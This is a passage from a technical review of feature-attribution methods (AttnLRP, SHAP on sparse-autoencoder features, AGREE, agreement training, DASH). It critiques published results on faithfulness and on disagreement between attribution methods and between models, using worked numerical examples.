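Achtibat and colleagues removed words or image patches in order of their scores, once starting with the most important and once with the least. A larger area between the two resulting curves means a better ranking.

| Method | Photographs, vision transformer | Film reviews, LLaMA 2 | Wikipedia, LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | – | – |
| AtMan (suppresses words inside attention) | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 |
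| Integrated Gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with a different rule for linear layers | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP beats KernelSHAP on photographs mostly because its rule for image models, which is unrelated to attention, gives positive contributions extra weight. CP-LRP's score rises from 2.53 to 6.06 when it adopts the same rule, and dividing relevance between attention weights and values then adds only 0.13. AttnLRP's new attention rules seem to matter more on language models, though there is no KernelSHAP result to compare with.

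You et al. used leave-one-out scores as the standard instead. On short film reviews, the correlation with these scores was 0.52 for CP-LRP and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, it was 0.26 for CP-LRP and 0.25 for AttnLRP. You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower result to its softmax rule. But CP-LRP also avoids the equal split between weights and values, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

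Leave-one-out is a questionable standard because it misses redundant words. In You and colleagues' own removal tests on the longer reviews, leave-one-out scored 3.14, AttnLRP 6.36 and CP-LRP 6.75. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore does not necessarily mean a worse ranking. The results do show that the two kinds of score measure different things: what happens when one word is removed, and how a rule divides the output that the whole text produced.

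### SHAP on sparse-autoencoder features

Individual neurons are often hard to interpret, so researchers also split a layer's state into learned directions. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that approximates the state as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. An attribution method can use these directions as its features. Researchers can then test the scores directly by changing a direction's strength and running the remaining layers.

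Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, ran such a test on GPT-2 Small, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features at layer 7. They trained two classifiers (*probes*), one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from these features whether a film review was positive. They then used SHAP and other methods to explain the probes.

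For the intervention, they increased each of 116 features, one at a time, at the last token and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. These were the features that the linear probe used and that were active in at least 5% of reviews. The table gives rank correlations between scores and effects, first ignoring signs and then including them. Bold marks correlations that remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, which guards against chance findings when running many tests.

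| Probe and scores | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: SHAP | **0.256** | −0.054 |
| Linear: probe weights | 0.096 | **0.410** |
| Neural: SHAP | **0.279** | −0.157 |
| Neural: Integrated Gradients | **0.278** | −0.046 |
| Neural: gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |
| Neural: size of first-layer weights | −0.011 | – |

SHAP scores modestly predicted which features mattered but not the direction of their effects, since none of the associations with direction remained significant after correction. Xie and Al-Moubayed report that four of eight tests remained significant for the linear probe, but they count SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input separately, although the three are identical for a linear model. If they are counted once, two of four tests remained significant.

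The positive results are also fragile. When the intervention was applied to every token instead of only the last one, none of the neural probe's seven tests gave a positive result. Nor did any of 150 tests on ten random samples of 20 features, though most correlations of this size would go undetected in samples that small.

The failure on direction is less surprising because SHAP explained the probe, while the intervention measured GPT-2. A feature can help a probe recognise positive reviews without making GPT-2 more likely to write "wonderful".

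Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged each feature's signed SHAP values over 2,000 reviews. For the linear probe, this average equals the feature's weight times the difference between its mean activation in those reviews and its mean activation in 100 background reviews. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference should be near zero, and its sign depends largely on chance. The probe weights alone lack this random factor, and they predicted direction best.

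Scores for single reviews support this reading. Among features active in a review, these scores had a correlation with the direction of the effect of 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural probe, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged scores. Single-review scores therefore match the direction more often than averaged scores do, but only slightly more often than chance. For the neural probe, the averaged scores correlated better with the size of the effect, at 0.371 against 0.077.

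Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on edits with a known effect. They either added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to a review or deleted its only sentiment word. SHAP scored a changed feature higher than an unchanged one 79% of the time for additions and 52% for deletions, where chance is 50%. They conclude that attribution detects the presence of an influence better than its absence. The position of the edits may also contribute to the difference, because the added clause always came at the end, where the probe reads the features, while the deleted word could be anywhere.

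SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural probe, far more closely than any of them correlated with the measured effects.

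## Averaging away disagreement between methods and between models

Analysts who run several attribution methods on one prediction often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 said they almost always use more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. All but one thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, so they compared the top-ranked features, their order and their signs instead. In a follow-up survey, 86% of responses described either an arbitrary way of settling disagreements, such as picking a favourite method, or no way of settling them.

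Krishna and colleagues also measured disagreement among six methods. On a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On news texts, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely on image regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. *XALIGN* (2026) finds that LIME and two versions of SHAP still sometimes differ in the direction or size of a feature's effect.

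### Different questions, different answers

Krishna and colleagues found that plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and that gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But plain gradients and SmoothGrad both disagreed with the other two methods. Even a linear model can produce this pattern, for example 2·x1 + x2 at x1 = 1 and x2 = 4.

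| Method | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients from (3, 3) | −4 | 1 |

The gradient row gives the effect of raising a feature by one unit, while the other rows give the effect of moving from a baseline to the input. Changing the baseline reverses the sign of x1's score. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with model complexity because different methods produce different false explanations, but in this example the methods disagree even though every number is correct.

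Sarpong and Commey recommend checking, before reporting a disagreement, that the methods explain the same output, use the same features, value function and baseline, and have small approximation errors. If two methods that compute their scores from the value function v pass all these checks, they can differ only in how they divide joint effects.

The choice of value function does not always matter. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns attributions into predictors and compares how well those predictors perform. Marginal and conditional SHAP scored 0.814 and 0.813 on one family of tree models, and 0.857 and 0.859 on another. However, the procedure first averages the attributions into curves, which may smooth out differences between the two methods on single predictions.

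### Combining several lists

Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, combine the lists from several methods in three steps:

1. **Rank.** They replace each method's scores with ranks, because the scales differ.
2. **Weight.** Each method gets a confidence weight equal to its average agreement with the others. One measure of agreement counts shared top features. Another checks whether inputs with similar explanations under one method also have similar explanations under the other.
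3. **Average.** They average the ranks using these weights.

The printed formulas give rank 1 to the most important feature and use the average ranks directly as feature weights, so the least important feature would get the most weight unless the code reverses the order.

To test the combined lists, Pirie and colleagues used them to weight the features in a nearest-neighbour predictor on eight datasets. AGREE did no better than a plain average of ranks for explanations of a whole model, but it matched or beat that average on seven datasets for explanations of single inputs. However, the test never runs the neural network whose predictions the lists explain. If that network relied on a useless feature, a faithful list would do badly because it would give that feature a high weight.

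Whether an average of attributions still describes the model depends on which attributions are averaged. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function, averaging them over several baselines gives the Shapley values of the averaged value function. In the table, the average of the last two rows is −1 and 2.5, which are the correct scores for a baseline of (1.5, 1.5). Averaging the first two rows gives 2 and 2.5, but these numbers mix slopes with changes in output. Measuring x2 in centimetres instead of metres would lower its average score from 2.5 to about 2 without changing the model's predictions.

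Averaging ranks also discards the attributions' signs and their total, so the result no longer satisfies completeness. Weighting methods by agreement counts nearly the same calculation twice when the set includes both gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

### Training a model until its explanations agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, change the model instead. They add a term for agreement between plain gradients and Integrated Gradients to the training loss, which they print as

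(1 − λ) · (prediction error) + λ · [μ · (rank correlation) + (1 − μ) · (ordinary correlation)].

Here λ sets the weight on agreement and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. Minimising this formula would lower the correlations, so the printed sign must be wrong.

The experiments used small networks trained on three tabular datasets. On the California housing data, setting λ to 0.5 raised the share of feature pairs that gradients and Integrated Gradients put in the same order from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the loss, the share rose from 56% to 79%. On the electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

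The scores still describe the model in use, but that model differs from the one ordinary training would have produced. Its outputs were closer to linear, but this alone did not explain the gain in agreement, because networks made similarly linear by penalising large weights showed almost no improvement. One reason may be that gradients and gradient times input can rank features differently even in an exactly linear model, as in the table.

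Schwarzschild and colleagues worried that the methods might agree on uninformative scores, so they added random features to the data. On the electricity data, LIME's top five features included at least one random feature in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after agreement training. With random rankings, the figure would be over 98%. This rules out meaningless scores, but a top-five list can exclude random features and still misstate the effects of the real ones. They say quality is hard to evaluate without correct scores for comparison, but infidelity can be measured using only the model's outputs.

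### Two models, two near-identical features

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) isolates disagreement between models by using only SHAP and comparing models that make the same predictions.

Suppose features 1 and 2 are each on in half the data and agree 99% of the time. Model A returns 10·z1 and model B returns 10·z2, where z1 and z2 are 1 when the corresponding feature is on and 0 when it is off. Both models are equally accurate. For an input with both features on and a baseline with both off, model A's Shapley values are 10 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, while model B's are 0 and 10.

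| Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Average of the two lists | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If a bank uses model A, the averaged scores wrongly imply that removing either feature lowers the output by 5. Removing feature 1 lowers it by 10, and removing feature 2 changes nothing, so an applicant who corrects an error in feature 2 would gain nothing. When one feature is removed at random, the averaged scores have an infidelity of 25, compared with 0 for model A's own scores.

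The averaged scores are exactly right for a different model, 5·z1 + 5·z2, which averages the predictions of A and B. A bank that wants to publish these scores could deploy that model. It could also keep model A and publish only the pair's score of 10, which is correct for both A and B.

Switching to the conditional value function nearly removes the disagreement. Model A then gives the features 2.55 and 2.45, and model B gives them 2.45 and 2.55. Each feature gets credit for the information it carries about the other, but the two models still rank the features in opposite orders.

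### The theorem on correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can have all of these properties:

- **Faithful.** If model f gives feature j a higher importance than feature k, the ranking puts j above k. Importance here means a score for the whole model, such as the average absolute SHAP value.
- **Stable.** The ranking is the same for every model in the class.
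- **Complete.** The ranking puts one feature of every pair above the other. This has nothing to do with scores summing to the output.

The main assumption, the *Rashomon property*, is that for any two features j and k in the same correlated group, j is more important than k in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, say j above k. Stability requires the same order for every model, so the ranking is unfaithful to the model in which k is more important.

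Caraker and colleagues summarise this as "pick two", which does not quite fit their definitions. Faithfulness and stability already conflict without completeness, because a ranking faithful to both models would have to put j above k and k above j. A tie would be unfaithful to both. "Pick two" is accurate if faithfulness only forbids ranking features in the opposite order to the model, which is how they treat ties later in the paper.

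The paper uses correlation to explain why such models exist. If swapping j and k leaves the data distribution unchanged, then swapping their roles in a model reverses their importance without changing the model's expected error. This argument requires the two features to be interchangeable, which correlation alone does not guarantee. It also works for uncorrelated features that matter equally. Correlation makes reversals more likely because moving weight from one correlated feature to the other reduces accuracy only slightly.

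Gradient-boosted trees amplify the effect. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier trees. If the first tree splits on one of two near-identical features, that feature can account for most of their shared signal, leaving little for the other.

### Averaging over M models

Caraker and colleagues divide the possible methods into two families. Rankings from a single model are faithful to it and complete, but two interchangeable features swap places in up to half of retrainings. Rankings from an ensemble are stable but report ties. (A fixed alphabetical order would also be stable and complete, but it would contradict half the models on such pairs, and they set rankings like this aside as suboptimal.)

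Their ensemble method, DASH, trains M models independently and averages each feature's importance. The variance of the average falls as 1/M. If Δ is the true difference in importance between two features and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models, keeping wrong orderings to 5% takes about

M = 2.71 · σ²/Δ².

Two features' average attributions over M models are rarely exactly equal, so the features are reported as tied when the difference is not statistically significant. A tie can therefore mean that the features matter equally or that M is too small to tell them apart.

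DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, which Caraker and colleagues present as an advantage, but its ranking therefore describes what training tends to produce rather than the model in use. For debugging the deployed model, they recommend showing that model's own scores with a warning. Even deploying the whole ensemble would not make the DASH scores exact, because DASH averages absolute values. For example, the models 15·z1 − 5·z2 and −5·z1 + 15·z2 average to 5·z1 + 5·z2. With both features on, the averaged model's scores are 5 and 5, but the two models' absolute scores average to 10 and 10.

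*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) offers a stricter alternative that keeps an ordering of features only if it holds for every sufficiently accurate model. Any ordering it keeps also holds for the deployed model, provided that model is in this set. But a single exception is enough to remove an ordering, and for neural networks the set of sufficiently accurate models may be too large to estimate.

The experiments show that the instability is real, though the headline figures need care. The results below are for boosted trees.

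| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Artificial data, correlation 0.9 | Features in the same group swapped order in 48% of model pairs |
| Breast-cancer data, two measures of tumour size, correlation 0.98 | Swapped order at a rate of 48% |
| 77 public datasets, 20 models each | 52 datasets (68%) had a correlated pair that swapped order more than 10% of the time |
| Lending Club loans, correlations up to 0.86 | No unstable pairs |

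Caraker and colleagues write that the most important feature changes in 68% of datasets, but the survey only checked whether each dataset had at least one unstable pair of features, and that pair could be far down the ranking. The Lending Club result confirms that correlated features can have a stable order if one is clearly more important.

Instability can still affect people. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications, 43% of rejected applicants got a different main reason for their rejection depending on which of 25 models the lender used.

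On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut the rate of swaps within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. For the two tumour measures, the rate was still 29.8% with 25 models and fell to zero only with 50. That zero is weak evidence that 50 models are enough, because only 50 were available, so any ensemble of 50 different models contains the same ones. By the paper's formula, this pair needs about 120.

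### When agreement is evidence

*XALIGN* argues that a pattern found by several methods is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. This is reasonable when the methods could have disagreed. But two of its three methods, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP, compute or estimate Shapley values, so with the same value function their agreement mainly checks the calculation. Agreement with LIME adds more evidence because LIME weights masked inputs differently.

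Explanations of different models can also agree because the method is insensitive to differences between the models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME and SHAP to 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality from two model families. LIME ranked the same feature first for essentially every model and test input, while SHAP's top features differed in 10% to 12% of comparisons. The paper attributes LIME's consistency to its local linear approximations and does not count it as validation.

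Agreement training and DASH produce agreement by design, so that agreement is weak evidence of faithfulness. Agreement between different scoring rules is more informative if they use the same value function. Shapley, Banzhaf and occlusion scores are equal for additive models, so a large gap between them reveals interactions, though a small gap doesn't rule them out. Even when complete and linear methods agree perfectly, Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about small changes to a feature still applies to them.

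Testing the deployed model directly gives stronger evidence than adding another method or model to the average. Switching off feature 2 in model A leaves the output at 10, so a score of 5 for that feature is wrong for model A, however many other models went into the average.
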